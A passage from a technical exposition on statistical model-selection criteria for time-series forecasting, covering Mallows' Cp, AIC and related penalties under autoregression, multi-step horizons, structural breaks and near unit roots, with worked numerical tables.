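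This helps to explain "double descent", in which prediction error rises steeply as p approaches n and then falls again. But the measure leaves out the excess bias, which can be severe. In the example with 300 independent predictors, the fit misses on average two-thirds of the variation that the predictors truly explain. Adding predictors helps only if it lowers variance, or brings the model closer to the true relationship, by enough to outweigh this loss.

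Luan and colleagues also derive estimates of prediction error. One is closely related to Sp, and another is equivalent to RCp⁺. They found that the second can be negative when p is close to n and developed a version that corrects the negative values. In their simulations, their estimator varied less than leave-one-out cross-validation, especially near p = n, and favoured smaller models than Cp or AIC did. The theory assumes that the analyst knows the noise variance and the covariance matrix of the predictors.

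*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* extends the idea to any prediction method, and one of its two measures includes the excess bias. The paper again matches a method to the least-squares regression with the same optimism, but measures that optimism at new predictor values. An interpolator fitted to 100 observations has zero training error, so if its prediction error at new values is 1.52σ², its optimism is also 1.52σ². A correctly specified least-squares regression with 50 normal predictors has the same optimism, so the interpolator has 50 degrees of freedom on this scale, compared with 100 on the classical one.

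In the paper's main illustration, with 100 observations and up to 300 predictors, the model that predicted best had more predictors than observations but relatively few degrees of freedom on the new scale. The calculation derives the degrees of freedom from an estimate of prediction error, whereas a covariance penalty does the reverse. A forecaster can use it to compare the complexity of models, but first needs to estimate their prediction errors by cross-validation or another method.

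## One-step-ahead forecasts from time series

An autoregression predicts each value of a series from the values just before it, so almost every observation is both an outcome and a predictor. The fixed-X argument holds the predictors constant and redraws the outcomes. With one lag, the predictors are y₁ to yₙ₋₁, so holding them constant leaves only yₙ to redraw.

The simplest autoregression has no constant:

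yₜ = a yₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where eₜ is the shock in period t. Least squares estimates a by â = Σ yₜyₜ₋₁ / Σ yₜ₋₁², and the fitted values are âyₜ₋₁. They are still a projection matrix times the outcomes, but the matrix now contains the same observations. The fit is therefore not linear in the data, and the proof that the degrees of freedom equal the number of coefficients no longer applies.

Stein's formula does not help either. Per unit of increase in yₜ, the estimate â changes by

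(yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₊₁ − 2âyₜ) / Σ yₛ₋₁².

The term yₜ₋₁ appears because yₜ is an outcome, and the other two appear because it is also a predictor. Multiplying by yₜ₋₁ and summing over the periods gives the divergence, which approaches 1 − a² in a long series. For a = 0.8 this is 0.36, although one estimated coefficient needs a penalty of about one degree of freedom. The formula assumes independent observations with fixed means, but here each observation's mean depends on the previous observation.

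### Covariance with the next observation

If new outcomes can depend on the old ones, the algebra of the optimism theorem leaves more terms:

optimism = (2/n) Σ [Cov(μ̂ᵢ, yᵢ) − Cov(μ̂ᵢ, y*ᵢ)] + (1/n) Σ [Var(y*ᵢ) − Var(yᵢ)].

*Unbiased Estimation of Structured Prediction Error* gives this identity in matrix form. Old and new outcomes must have the same means, and the last sum is zero if they also have the same variances.

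In an autoregression the mean moves with the data, and a good forecast ought to covary with the next outcome through that mean. Only covariance with the next shock matters for optimism. Let f be the forecast of yₙ₊₁ = μₙ₊₁ + eₙ₊₁. Then

E(yₙ₊₁ − f)² = σ² + E(μₙ₊₁ − f)² + 2E[eₙ₊₁(μₙ₊₁ − f)].

Both μₙ₊₁ and f are fixed by the end of period n, so the last term averages to zero if the next shock has mean zero whatever happened before. The corresponding term for a past shock does not average to zero, because that shock helped determine the estimated coefficients.

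When the next error is predictable, its covariance with the forecast changes the expected squared forecast error. Suppose the forecast is the average of the same ten observations, with variance 4 and correlations of 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Its covariance with the eleventh observation is (4/10)(0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.40, and the expected squared forecast error falls by twice this covariance, or 0.80.

| Quantity | Expected value |
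|---|---|
| Training error | 2.96 |
| Training error plus the usual penalty, 2σ²/n | 3.76 |
| Squared error on the next observation | 4.24 |
| Squared error on an independent run of the series | 5.04 |

The usual penalty is too small for either target, but a forecaster who noticed the correlation would do better to change the model than to change the penalty. On average, half of each departure from the mean carries over to the next period, so a forecaster who knew the mean and used the last observation could reduce the expected squared error to 3.

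### Why Mallows' penalty still works in long series

Hansen (2008), in *Least-squares forecast averaging*, showed that Mallows' criterion is approximately unbiased for a stationary series. He proved this for weighted averages of forecasts, which include a single model with k coefficients as a special case. The true mean μₜ may depend on infinitely many predictors, including past values of the series, and the model uses the first k.

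Let y, μ and e be the columns of outcomes, means and shocks, and let H be the projection matrix for the model's predictors X. The fitted values are Hμ + He, so the residual sum of squares is

RSS = Σ(μₜ − μ̂ₜ)² + eᵀe + 2eᵀ(I − H)μ − 2eᵀHe.

The expected value of the first sum is n times the risk, and that of eᵀe is nσ². Hansen treats the third term as zero on average. Adding Mallows' penalty then gives

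E[RSS + 2kσ²] ≈ n(risk + σ²) + 2(kσ² − E[eᵀHe]).

With fixed predictors, E[eᵀHe] is exactly kσ². For a time series, Hansen shows that it approaches kσ² as n grows. He writes it as

eᵀHe = (Xᵀe/√n)ᵀ (XᵀX/n)⁻¹ (Xᵀe/√n).

In a long stationary series, the averages in XᵀX/n converge to a fixed matrix V. Each entry of Xᵀe is a sum of products of a predictor and the shock that follows it. If the shocks are unpredictable and have constant variance, a central limit theorem makes Xᵀe/√n approximately normal with covariance matrix σ²V. Then eᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe is approximately distributed as σ² times the sum of k squared independent standard normal variables, which has expectation kσ².

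That argument covers only the risk within the sample. A forecaster needs the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) for period n + 1, which exceeds σ² by the expected square of xₙ₊₁ᵀ(a − â), where a and â are now the vectors of true and estimated coefficients. Hansen replaces xₙ₊₁ with the predictors of a typical period in the sample. This changes little in a long series, because a single period has hardly any influence on â.

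### What happens when an assumption fails

Hansen's formal assumption is that the shock has mean zero given the current predictors, but his central limit theorem needs it to be unpredictable from the whole past. Suppose yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where the error uₜ is half of the previous error plus a fresh shock. Least squares with one lag then estimates 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the term eᵀHe, with u in place of e, grows in proportion to n. The forecaster can rescue the argument by rewriting the process as

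yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − 0.25yₜ₋₂ + shock.

The shock is now unpredictable, and the one-lag model simply omits a useful predictor. Its coefficient of 0.8 is the best one for forecasting from one lag.

Omitted lags cause a subtler problem through the term eᵀ(I − H)μ, which Hansen sets to zero. A shock raises later values of the series, so it is correlated with later means. Suppose a forecaster fits only a constant to 100 observations of the series in the table, whose shocks have variance 3. Mallows' criterion per observation, computed with the correct σ², averages 3.94, while the in-sample target, the risk plus σ², is 4.00 and the MSFE is 4.04. The criterion's shortfall of 0.06 from the in-sample target is as large as the penalty. The shortfall shrinks with the omitted coefficient, so it matters least when two models are nearly equally good.

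Unequal variances also change the penalty. Suppose there is one normally distributed predictor with mean zero, and the variance of the shock is proportional to the predictor's square. The largest predictor values, which have the most influence on the coefficient, then have the noisiest outcomes. The expectation of eᵀHe approaches 3σ² instead of σ², so the usual penalty is a third of what it should be.

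Hansen also keeps the set of models fixed while the series grows. If the forecaster adds longer lags as data accumulate, an approximation that works for each fixed model can still be poor for some model in the growing set. Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, prove an approximation that holds for all lag lengths at once, but only if the maximum number of lags grows a little more slowly than √n. They also require the shocks to have a sufficiently smooth distribution with finite moments of every order. These conditions keep the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix from becoming very large too often, which could distort the average error even when the typical error is barely affected.

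Stationarity has to hold in the forecast period as well as within the sample. If the level of a series rises by 3 immediately after the last observation, the expected squared error of an otherwise unbiased forecast rises by 9. The jump doesn't change the sample, so it doesn't change Cp, AIC or any other in-sample criterion.

### Forecasting a copy or the same series

Approximate unbiasedness for each model does not guarantee that the model with the lowest criterion forecasts well. A separate line of work studies this for autoregressions of unknown order. It assumes that the series follows an autoregression with infinitely many lags, and that the forecaster fits models with 1, 2, … up to K lags to it. For a model with k lags, the MSFE exceeds σ² by approximately

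L(k) = kσ²/N + b(k),

where N = n − K is the number of periods used for fitting. The first part is the cost of estimating k coefficients. The second, b(k), is the increase in error from ignoring longer lags even if the forecaster knew the best k coefficients.

One of the processes that Ing and Wei simulate is yₜ = eₜ − 0.8eₜ₋₁ with σ² = 1. It has a short formula, but as an autoregression it has infinitely many lags. With N = 200, the two costs are:

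| Lags, k | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation, k/N | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| Omitted lags, b(k) | 0.128 | 0.043 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| L(k) | 0.138 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.070 |

Seven lags are best. With N = 2,000 the best number is 12, because b(k) falls exponentially and the best number grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. *Sequentially decoupling estimators for Box-Jenkins model estimation* (2026) applies the same principle to models with an external input. It recommends a number of lags that grows logarithmically, chosen by AIC. The penalty is 4 per lag, since each lag adds a coefficient for the outcome and one for the input.

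Shibata (1980) derived a lower bound for the error of such forecasts when the shocks are normal, in *Asymptotically Efficient Selection of the Order of the Model for Estimating Parameters*. AIC and FPE reach this bound in the limit, so they are asymptotically efficient, meaning that the excess error of the order they select, divided by the lowest L(k), tends to one.

Shibata's result concerns forecasts of an independent copy of the series, the same target Akaike used for FPE. The forecaster estimates the order and coefficients from one run and applies them to the latest values of another. In practice, forecasters have only one run, so its last few observations help to select the order and estimate the coefficients, and then serve as the predictors. Ing and Wei call this same-realization prediction, and they were the first to prove that AIC is efficient for it. Their theorem also covers FPE,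 Cp and Sp.

The proof also requires, roughly, that L(k) rise clearly on both sides of its minimum. Otherwise the selected order could be far from the best one, in ways that depend on the same observations used for the forecast. This condition holds for the process in the table and for all the usual stationary models that combine autoregressive and moving-average terms.

The two kinds of forecast can have different errors. In the earlier example, with a constant fitted to 100 observations, the MSFE is 4.04 for the next observation of the same series and 4.12 for a copy. Ing and Wei cite a more extreme case, a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a shock. With a correctly specified model, the excess error in forecasting the walk itself is about 15% of that in forecasting an independent walk.

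Their simulations indicate that convergence to this limit can be slow. For series of 60 to 1,000 observations, they divided the excess error of AIC's forecasts by that of the best single order. The ratio was about 1.25 or 1.5 for many of the processes and hardly improved with more data. It was worst for series that were nearly pure noise, and for one of these it was 3.10 with 60 observations and still 1.99 with 1,000. Even there the difference in MSFE is small, because the best order's MSFE is only about 2% above the noise variance and AIC's would be roughly 7% above it.

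AIC looks much worse against a stricter standard, an imaginary forecaster who knows the true mean of the next observation and picks the best order for each sample. For the process in the table, AIC's excess error was 5.6 times this forecaster's with 60 observations and 16.2 times with 1,000. On an independent copy, where the error is averaged over the new predictor values, the ratios were only 1.5 and 1.4. Much of the difference must be luck that no one could exploit, because with up to 31 forecasts to choose from, one will usually land close to the true mean by chance. Ing and Wei are more hopeful, and conjecture that a criterion based on a reliable estimate of the error given the latest observations would beat AIC.

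### Why no finite model may be true

Efficiency depends on the assumption that every candidate model leaves something out. Suppose the true model has one lag, and AIC chooses between one and two. In a long series, AIC adds the useless second lag about 16% of the time, the same rate as for Cp. It does so in the samples where the estimated second coefficient is furthest from zero, so the excess error averages 1.57σ²/n, compared with σ²/n from always fitting one lag. This 57% increase does not shrink as the series gets longer.

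If the true order is infinite, the best order grows with the length of the series, so a few unnecessary lags matter proportionally less. At a best order of 50, one more lag would raise the forecast error from estimating the coefficients by only 2%.

BIC, by contrast, is consistent when a finite order is true but selects too few lags when there is no such order. If b(k) is proportional to 1/k², raising the penalty weight per coefficient from AIC's 2 to 3 increases the excess error by about 6% in large samples. The same formula gives 46% for a weight of 6.9, which is BIC's weight at 1,000 observations. The forecaster can use another fixed weight above 1 without losing efficiency in the limit only when b(k) falls exponentially, as in the table.

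A single criterion cannot simply combine both advantages. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) cites Yang's proof that AIC attains the best possible rate for worst-case squared error in nested regressions, and that no method that reliably finds the true model can. It proves a similar result for models that combine several distributions. These results don't rule out a method that is efficient for each fixed process, whether its order is finite or infinite. Ing (2007), in *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series*, gave the first efficiency result that covers both cases.

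Some recent criteria are still designed to find the true order. *A GPH-Filtered Hannan–Rissanen Information Criterion for ARFIMA Order Selection* (2026) presents one for series with long memory, whose correlations fade very slowly. Its penalty per coefficient has to be larger than the estimation error in the fit, so that the criterion eventually rejects unnecessary terms, but small enough to keep necessary ones. A forecaster who thinks the true process has no finite order has little reason to want a criterion that finds the true order.

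The shocks need not be independent. Jirak and Köstenberger (2024), in *Sharp oracle inequalities and universality of the AIC and FPE*, proved that both criteria remain efficient for a broad class of stationary series, including models in which calm and turbulent periods alternate. Their condition is that replacing one underlying random input with a fresh draw changes the value of the series l periods later by an amount that fades quickly enough as l grows. This weaker condition is valuable in practice because, as they point out, there is no straightforward way to check from data whether shocks are independent.

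This result is consistent with the example in which turbulence tripled the penalty, because here the number of lags grows. Turbulence today is closely related to the last few values but hardly at all to distant ones, so the ordinary penalty is right for most of the lags in a long model. The proof covers forecasts of an independent copy. A forecaster with a short model and volatile data should still expect some distortion.

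### Corrections for correlated errors

Sometimes the forecaster prefers to leave the correlation in the errors, for example when regressing sales on price and wants the price coefficient to keep its plain meaning. Cheng, Ing and Yu (2015), in *Toward optimal model averaging in regression models with time series errors*, adapt Mallows' criterion to this case. Let C be the covariance matrix of the errors. They fit the regression by generalized least squares, which weights the data by C⁻¹, and for a single model the criterion is

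(y − μ̂)ᵀC⁻¹(y − μ̂) + 2k.

Weighting by C⁻¹ amounts to transforming the data so that the errors are uncorrelated with variance 1. If each error is half the previous one plus a shock, the transformation subtracts half the previous period's values from each period's outcome and predictors and rescales the result. The usual count of coefficients is then correct again.

C is normally unknown. Cheng and colleagues estimate its inverse from the residuals of a large regression, in effect by fitting autoregressions to them. They prove that the criterion remains efficient if this estimate converges fast enough. The result again requires that every candidate model leave something out. It also requires the errors to be independent of the predictors, which rules out using past outcomes as predictors. The criterion measures only how well the method estimates the regression means, so it does not reflect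 any improvement in forecasts from using the last residual to predict the next error.

*Unbiased Estimation of Structured Prediction Error* deals with new outcomes that share part of their noise with the old ones. Suppose a chain uses one week's sales at ten shops to predict the next week's. The shops have the same expected sales, and the noise has variance 4, of which 3 comes from lasting local conditions, unrelated between shops, and 1 from noise that is new each week. The identity for dependent data subtracts the covariance due to the lasting part, so the optimism for a linear smoother S is 2 × 1 × tr(S)/10.

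| Forecast for each shop | Training error | Prediction error, all noise fresh | Prediction error, 3 of 4 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten shops | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| The shop's own last figure | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The ordinary penalty would rank the average first, whereas with shared noise the shop's own last figure is much better.

For nonlinear methods and normal data, *Unbiased Estimation of Structured Prediction Error* splits each new outcome into the part that a regression on the old outcomes predicts and a remainder that is independent of them. It then applies the version of the coupled bootstrap for correlated noise. The forecaster has to supply the covariances and can, for example, estimate them by fitting a smooth curve that relates covariance to distance, using the residuals of the method being evaluated. In simulations without shared noise, estimating the covariances this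 way reduced accuracy by at most 5%.

Cross-validation does not easily solve this problem. In a regression with 100 observations and five predictors, both ordinary cross-validation and a version that held out whole neighbourhoods were biased, even when the new outcomes were independent of the old ones. Leaving a gap around each held-out observation can make it nearly independent of the fitting data, which makes the error estimate too high if the future outcome will be correlated with the sample, as the next value of a time series usually is. The gap removes information that will be available for the real forecast.

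## Multi-step forecasts, structural breaks and near unit roots

Mallows' penalty of 2σ² per coefficient is approximately right for one-step forecasts if the shocks are unpredictable with constant variance, the series is stationary and the forecaster chose the predictors without looking at the outcomes. Forecasts several periods ahead have correlated errors. A search for the date of a structural break makes the predictors depend on the outcomes, and a series close to a random walk is barely stationary. The covariance can be recalculated in all three cases and can be several times what the number of coefficients implies.

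### Forecasts several periods ahead

A forecaster with quarterly data who wants a forecast for the same quarter of next year can regress each outcome directly on predictors from h = 4 quarters earlier:

yₜ = xₜ₋ₕᵀβ + eₜ,

where xₜ₋ₕ is the list of k predictors known at the time. The error eₜ contains everything that happened in the h periods in between. If the series follows yₜ = ayₜ₋₁ + uₜ with independent shocks uₜ, then

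eₜ = uₜ + auₜ₋₁ + … + aʰ⁻¹uₜ₋ₕ₊₁.

With h = 4, the errors for two successive quarters have three shocks in common. Errors up to h − 1 periods apart are therefore correlated, even though the shocks are independent.

To find the penalty, let σ² be the variance of the h-step error and let R be the expected squared error from estimating the coefficients. The error in the forecast period contains only shocks that occur after the sample ends, so the MSFE is σ² + R. The expected training error is σ² + R − (2/n)E[eᵀHe], where H is again the projection matrix. The MSFE therefore exceeds the expected training error by (2/n)E[eᵀHe], the same expression as for one-step forecasts. As in the one-step case, Hansen treats the latest predictor values as typical of the sample, and he notes that this assumption needs a more careful justification.

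The horizon changes the value of this expectation. In the one-step argument, XᵀX/n approached a fixed matrix, here called Q, and Xᵀe/√n was approximately normal with covariance matrix σ²Q, so the expectation approached kσ². In an h-step forecast, the covariance matrix, Ω, also includes the covariances between products of predictor and error up to h − 1 periods apart:

Ω = Σ E[xₜ₋ₕ₋ⱼ eₜ₋ⱼ eₜ xₜ₋ₕᵀ], summed over j from −(h − 1) to h − 1.

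The expectation of eᵀHe now approaches tr(Q⁻¹Ω), so the optimism is approximately 2σ²B/n, where

B = tr(Q⁻¹Ω)/σ².

B replaces k. Econometricians have corrected standard errors for overlapping forecast errors since Lars Peter Hansen and Hodrick pointed out the problem in 1980. Takeuchi derived the corresponding correction to AIC for misspecified models in 1976, but it has had little effect on how people choose models.

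### How large the multi-step penalty gets

Suppose that the predictors are independent of the errors and of each other, and that each one follows an autoregression with coefficient ρ. Then

B = k[1 + 2 Σ ρʲ corr(eₜ, eₜ₋ⱼ)], summed over j from 1 to h − 1.

In Hansen's example, each error is an equally weighted sum of the last h shocks, so the correlation between errors j periods apart is 1 − j/h. With h = 4 and ρ = 0.9, the bracket is 1 + 2(0.675 + 0.405 + 0.182) = 3.52. Other combinations of h and ρ give these values of B/k.

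| Horizon, h | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.06 | 3.52 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.50 | 6.19 | 8 |
| 12 | 1 | 2.67 | 8.24 | 12 |

If the predictors are uncorrelated over time, the ordinary penalty is correct at any horizon, however much the errors overlap. If the predictors are very persistent, B approaches kh. Successive observations then repeat nearly the same information, so n of them provide only about as much information as n/h independent observations.

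The courier company's four regressions, from the comparison of Cp with related criteria, show how this affects model choice. Suppose their residual sums of squares had come from forecasts four weeks ahead, with ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 1.

| Coefficients, k | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 110 | 97 | 92 | 88 |
| RSS + 2k | 114 | 105 | 108 | 112 |
| RSS + 2B | 124.1 | 125.2 | 148.4 | 172.6 |

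The company would now choose two coefficients instead of four. The margin is only 1.1, but it depends on the estimate σ² = 1, which came from dividing 88 by 100 − 12. That divisor is too large when the errors overlap, because the expected RSS of a correct model is about (n − B)σ², and B is 42.3 for the largest regression. Dividing 88 by 57.7 instead gives a variance of 1.53 and raises the first two totals to 131.5 and 140.0. The approximation is rough when B is such a large share of n, but the smaller model now has a clearly lower total.

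A long autoregression is less affected than these figures suggest. If yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + uₜ and we forecast four periods ahead from the latest value alone, the formula gives B = 3.48. Each earlier value added as a predictor raises B by only 1. The part of each added lag that the lags already in the model don't explain is uncorrelated over time, so it adds the amount shown in the ρ = 0 column.

This helps reconcile the multi-step penalty with the efficiency results of Shibata and of Ing and Wei, which support ordinary criteria for choosing among long autoregressions. Hansen suggests that the distortion may be irrelevant in that setting, because the choice is always between k and k + 1 lags, with k growing. A forecaster choosing between seven and eight lags can probably keep the usual penalty, but it is much too small for deciding whether to include a persistent outside predictor, such as an interest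 rate, in a forecast for next year.

### Leave-h-out cross-validation

Using B directly requires an estimate of Ω. Hansen prefers leave-h-out cross-validation, which does not require one. For each period t, the forecaster removes the observations from t − h + 1 to t + h − 1, fits the regression to the rest and predicts yₜ. The criterion is the average squared error of these predictions. Each fit leaves out 2h − 1 observations (seven for a forecast four periods ahead), although the text of Hansen's draft gives the number as 2h + 1.

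A single fit to the full sample gives all the errors. Let P be the block of the projection matrix H that corresponds to the removed observations. Multiplying their ordinary residuals by (I − P)⁻¹ gives their errors when they are left out of the fit, and the middle one is the error for period t. With h = 1, this reduces to dividing the residual by 1 − Hₜₜ.

In one-step forecasting, such a gap discards information that the real forecast will use. An h-step forecaster doesn't yet know the shocks between the last observation and the forecast period, so the gap reproduces the conditions of the real forecast.

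Hansen shows that the criterion is approximately the training error plus (2/n)tr(Q̂⁻¹Ω̂). Like Ω, Ω̂ sums products of residuals and predictors over period t and the h − 1 periods on each side. Leave-one-out includes only the term for period t, so it has the same bias as AIC and Mallows' criterion.

The constant in a regression is the most persistent predictor possible. Suppose a forecaster fits only a mean to 50 observations and uses it to forecast four periods ahead. The errors have variance 1 and correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three periods, as in Hansen's example.

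| Quantity | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Training error | 0.92 |
| Training error plus the ordinary penalty, 2/50 | 0.96 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.96 |
| Leave-four-out | 1.09 |
| MSFE | 1.08 |

The leave-four-out estimate is slightly too high because each fit uses only about 43 observations. This bias grows with the horizon. For forecasts 12 months ahead, each fit omits 23 observations, nearly half of a 50-month series.

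Hansen's simulations used 50 observations and horizons of 4, 8 and 12. When he generated the data from a first-order autoregression, the methods differed little at a horizon of 4. At longer horizons, leave-h-out had a much lower MSFE than leave-one-out if the series was persistent.

Long horizons also favour small models because there is less to predict. In the autoregression above, the coefficient on the latest value is aʰ. If a is 0.7, the coefficient falls from 0.7 at one step to 0.014 at 12 steps, which is hardly worth estimating. In another simulation with 50 observations, Hansen mixed the least-squares forecast with a forecast of zero. The best weight on least squares was close to 1 at one step and, for all but the most persistent series, close to zero at 12 steps.

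### The cost of searching for a break

A structural break is a change in a regression's coefficients at some date. If k coefficients change at a known date, the forecaster estimates 2k coefficients instead of k, and the ordinary penalty applies. Usually the date is unknown, so the forecaster tries every possible date and keeps the one with the lowest RSS. *Averaging Estimators for Regressions with a Possible Structural Break* (Hansen, 2009) calculates how much this search adds to the penalty.

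In a regression with only a constant, a break is a shift in the level of the series. Allowing a shift at one particular date lets the fit absorb any chance difference between the average noise before and after it. This uses one degree of freedom if the date is chosen in advance. If the date is instead chosen by searching the sample and there is no true break, the search finds the date where the chance difference is most striking. With the first and last 15% of the sample excluded, this search uses 3.98 degrees of freedom on average. If there is a very large break, its date is clear from the data, and Hansen's formula again gives 1 degree of freedom.

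The harm from an intermediate break depends on its size and date, and the forecaster can't estimate the size accurately enough to calculate that harm. Suppose the level may have shifted halfway through the sample. If the date is known, the estimated shift has a standard error of 2σ/√n. As with any coefficient, fitting the shift improves the forecast on average only if the true shift is larger than one standard error. A longer series makes the estimate more precise, but it also makes smaller shifts worth fitting, so the forecaster is no better able to tell whether the true shift is large enough to be worth fitting.

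As a practical solution, Hansen averages the two extremes, which gives (3.98 + 1)/2 = 2.49 for one coefficient. The table gives the extra degrees of freedom for a break, again with 15% excluded at each end.

| Coefficients that may change | Date known | Date searched, no true break | Hansen's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.98 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.18 | 8.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 18.4 | 14.2 |

A wider search increases the average, which rises to 3.28 for one coefficient if the forecaster excludes only 1% of the sample at each end.

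Mallows' criterion with this penalty selects the break if it lowers the RSS by more than 2 × 2.49 = 4.98 times the noise variance. The standard test (Andrews, 1993) uses a threshold of 8.68 times the noise variance at the 5% level. The criterion therefore finds breaks more often, and it would report one in roughly a quarter of series that have none. A forecaster who ignored the search over break dates and used the known-date threshold of 2 would report a false break in about three-quarters of such series.

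### Is the break penalty large enough?

Hansen's average leaves out part of the covariance. The RSS contains the term 2eᵀ(I − P)μ, where P is now the projection matrix for the regression with the estimated break. Hansen takes the mean of this term to be zero, as he did for one-step forecasts. But P depends on the noise through the estimated break date, so the mean need not be zero.

Suppose the level of a series rises from 10 to 12 after period 50, and the noise in period 51 is −1.5. The observation is 10.5, which is closer to the old level, so least squares tends to place the break one period late. The fitted value for period 51 is then about 10 instead of 12. The low observation has lowered its own fitted value, and the penalty has to include the covariance this effect creates between observations and their fitted values. The covariance does not disappear when the break is large, because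 although fewer periods are misplaced, each one is fitted further from its true mean.

Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj (2010), in *Model Selection Criteria in Multivariate Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, include this effect. In units of the noise variance, their version of Mallows' criterion adds 6 for each estimated break date and the usual 2 for each new coefficient, so a date carries the same penalty as three coefficients. Ninomiya (2015), in *Change-point model selection via AIC*, derives the same figure for AIC. Hall, Osborn and Sakkas, in *Inference on structural breaks using information criteria*, also count each break as three regression coefficients.

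For one changing coefficient, the large-break extreme is then 1 + 3 = 4 instead of 1. The no-break extreme is still 3.98, because the missing term is zero when there is no break. Averaging the corrected extremes would raise the threshold from 4.98 to about 8, not far below the 5% test's threshold of 8.68. The value for a moderate break is still unknown, because it need not lie between the extremes.

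A penalty that is too small on average can still give good estimates. Hansen compared rules for estimating the size of a break by the most their squared error could exceed that of the best possible weighted average of the estimates with and without a break. For one coefficient, this worst-case excess was 21.1 for always fitting a break, 17.6 for the 5% test and 9.9 for the threshold of 4.98, all in units of σ²/n. For ten coefficients, the test and the Mallows rule were about equal, at 46.2 and 47.6, while averaging the estimates with and without a break gave 8.4.

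Leaving the search for breaks out of the penalty altogether has worse consequences. Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj simulated samples of 120 observations from a first-order autoregression with no breaks, and let each criterion choose up to five breaks and four lags. Ordinary AIC, BIC and Cp each chose five breaks and no lags in 40% to 48% of the samples. The modified criteria largely corrected this. However, Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj measured how often each criterion chose the true model, not how well it forecast.

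For a forecaster, only the coefficients after the break matter. Suppose the level shifted by s after a share q of the sample, and the date is known. A forecast from the whole-sample average has a squared bias of q²s², whereas the in-sample squared bias averages q(1 − q)s². Fitting the break removes this bias but raises the forecast's variance, because the new level is an average of only (1 − q)n observations. Forecast and in-sample risk have the same break-even point, and fitting the break lowers both if s² is greater than σ²/[nq(1 − q)]. The gain or loss in forecast risk is q/(1 − q) times the in-sample one, or 2.3 times for a break 70% of the way through the sample and 0.18 times for one at 15%.

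An earlier draft of the article, Hansen (2007), also compared the methods on forecast error. Always fitting a break worked well when the break was late and badly when it was early. The 5% test did the opposite. It did badly with late breaks because a forecaster who misses one relies mostly on outdated observations.

### Series close to a random walk

A random walk has an autoregressive coefficient of exactly 1, which econometricians call a unit root. Many economic series have an estimated coefficient a little below 1, and the forecaster has to decide whether to use the estimate or impose a unit root. In *Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root*, Hansen (2010) compares the two options for one-step forecasts.

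With a trend and no extra lags, the unrestricted model has three coefficients, because it regresses the change in the series on a constant, a time trend and the previous level. The restricted model imposes the unit root and drops the trend and the previous level. Only the constant remains, so the model forecasts every change as the average change so far.

The theory sets the autoregressive coefficient to 1 + c/n, where n is the number of observations and the local-to-unity parameter c is zero for a random walk and negative for a series that returns to its trend. With c = −10, the coefficient is 0.90 for 100 observations and 0.95 for 200. The coefficient approaches 1 as the series gets longer, so the choice stays equally difficult. If the coefficient stayed at 0.90, a long enough series would make the choice easy, and the theory would be a poor guide to a series of 100 observations. Kejriwal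 and Yu (2021), in *Generalized forecast averaging in autoregressions with a near unit root*, stress that no method can estimate c consistently. The typical error in the estimated coefficient is proportional to 1/n, so the error in c does not shrink as n grows.

For the unrestricted model, the correct count is 3 when c is far below zero and rises to 7.3 as c approaches zero, the unit root. The one-step argument fails there because XᵀX/n, or any rescaled version of it, no longer converges to a fixed matrix. The previous level of a random walk is the sum of all past shocks, and the size of its swings remains random however long the series is. Least squares also tends to fit a trend through these swings, so the estimated model returns to the trend even though the series does not.

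The restricted model's count moves in the other direction. It equals (eᶜ − 1)/c, which falls from 1 at the unit root to 0.10 at c = −10. The average change is the last value minus the first, divided by n. The last value of a random walk contains every shock in full, but when a series returns to its trend, most shocks have faded by the end of the sample, so the average change has little covariance with them.

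The restricted model can have high risk despite a low penalty count, because it ignores the return to trend. The table, based on Hansen's formulas, gives the model's penalty count and its risk for one-step forecasts, with risk in units of σ²/n.

| c | Autoregressive coefficient, n = 100 | Penalty count | In-sample risk | Forecast risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.37 | 2.21 |
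| −5 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| −10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4.90 | 6.05 |
| −20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 9.83 | 11.03 |

The two models have the same in-sample risk, about 4.2, at c = −8.5. With 100 observations, imposing a unit root therefore gives a lower in-sample risk whenever the true coefficient is above 0.915, even though the restriction is false for every coefficient below 1. At c = −10, imposing the unit root raises the MSFE by only about 6% of the noise variance.

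In-sample and forecast risk differ because the restricted model makes two mistakes that reinforce each other at the end of the sample. Suppose a series of 100 observations with a coefficient of 0.9 started at zero, has no trend and now stands at 5. Its expected change is −0.5. The restricted model extrapolates the average change, a rise of 5 over 100 periods, so it forecasts a further rise of 0.05 and misses the expected change by 0.55. Earlier in the sample, the average change and the level at the time often had opposite signs, so the two mistakes partly cancelled. Mallows' criterion estimates in-sample risk, so even with the correct count it understates the restricted model's forecast risk.

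### Why testing for a unit root first works badly

The exact penalties depend on c, so a forecaster cannot use them. For the restricted model, Hansen substitutes the count at c = 0, which is 1. For the unrestricted model, he substitutes the count far from the unit root, which is 3. The result is the ordinary Mallows criterion, which selects the unrestricted model if its two extra coefficients lower the RSS by more than 4 times the noise variance.

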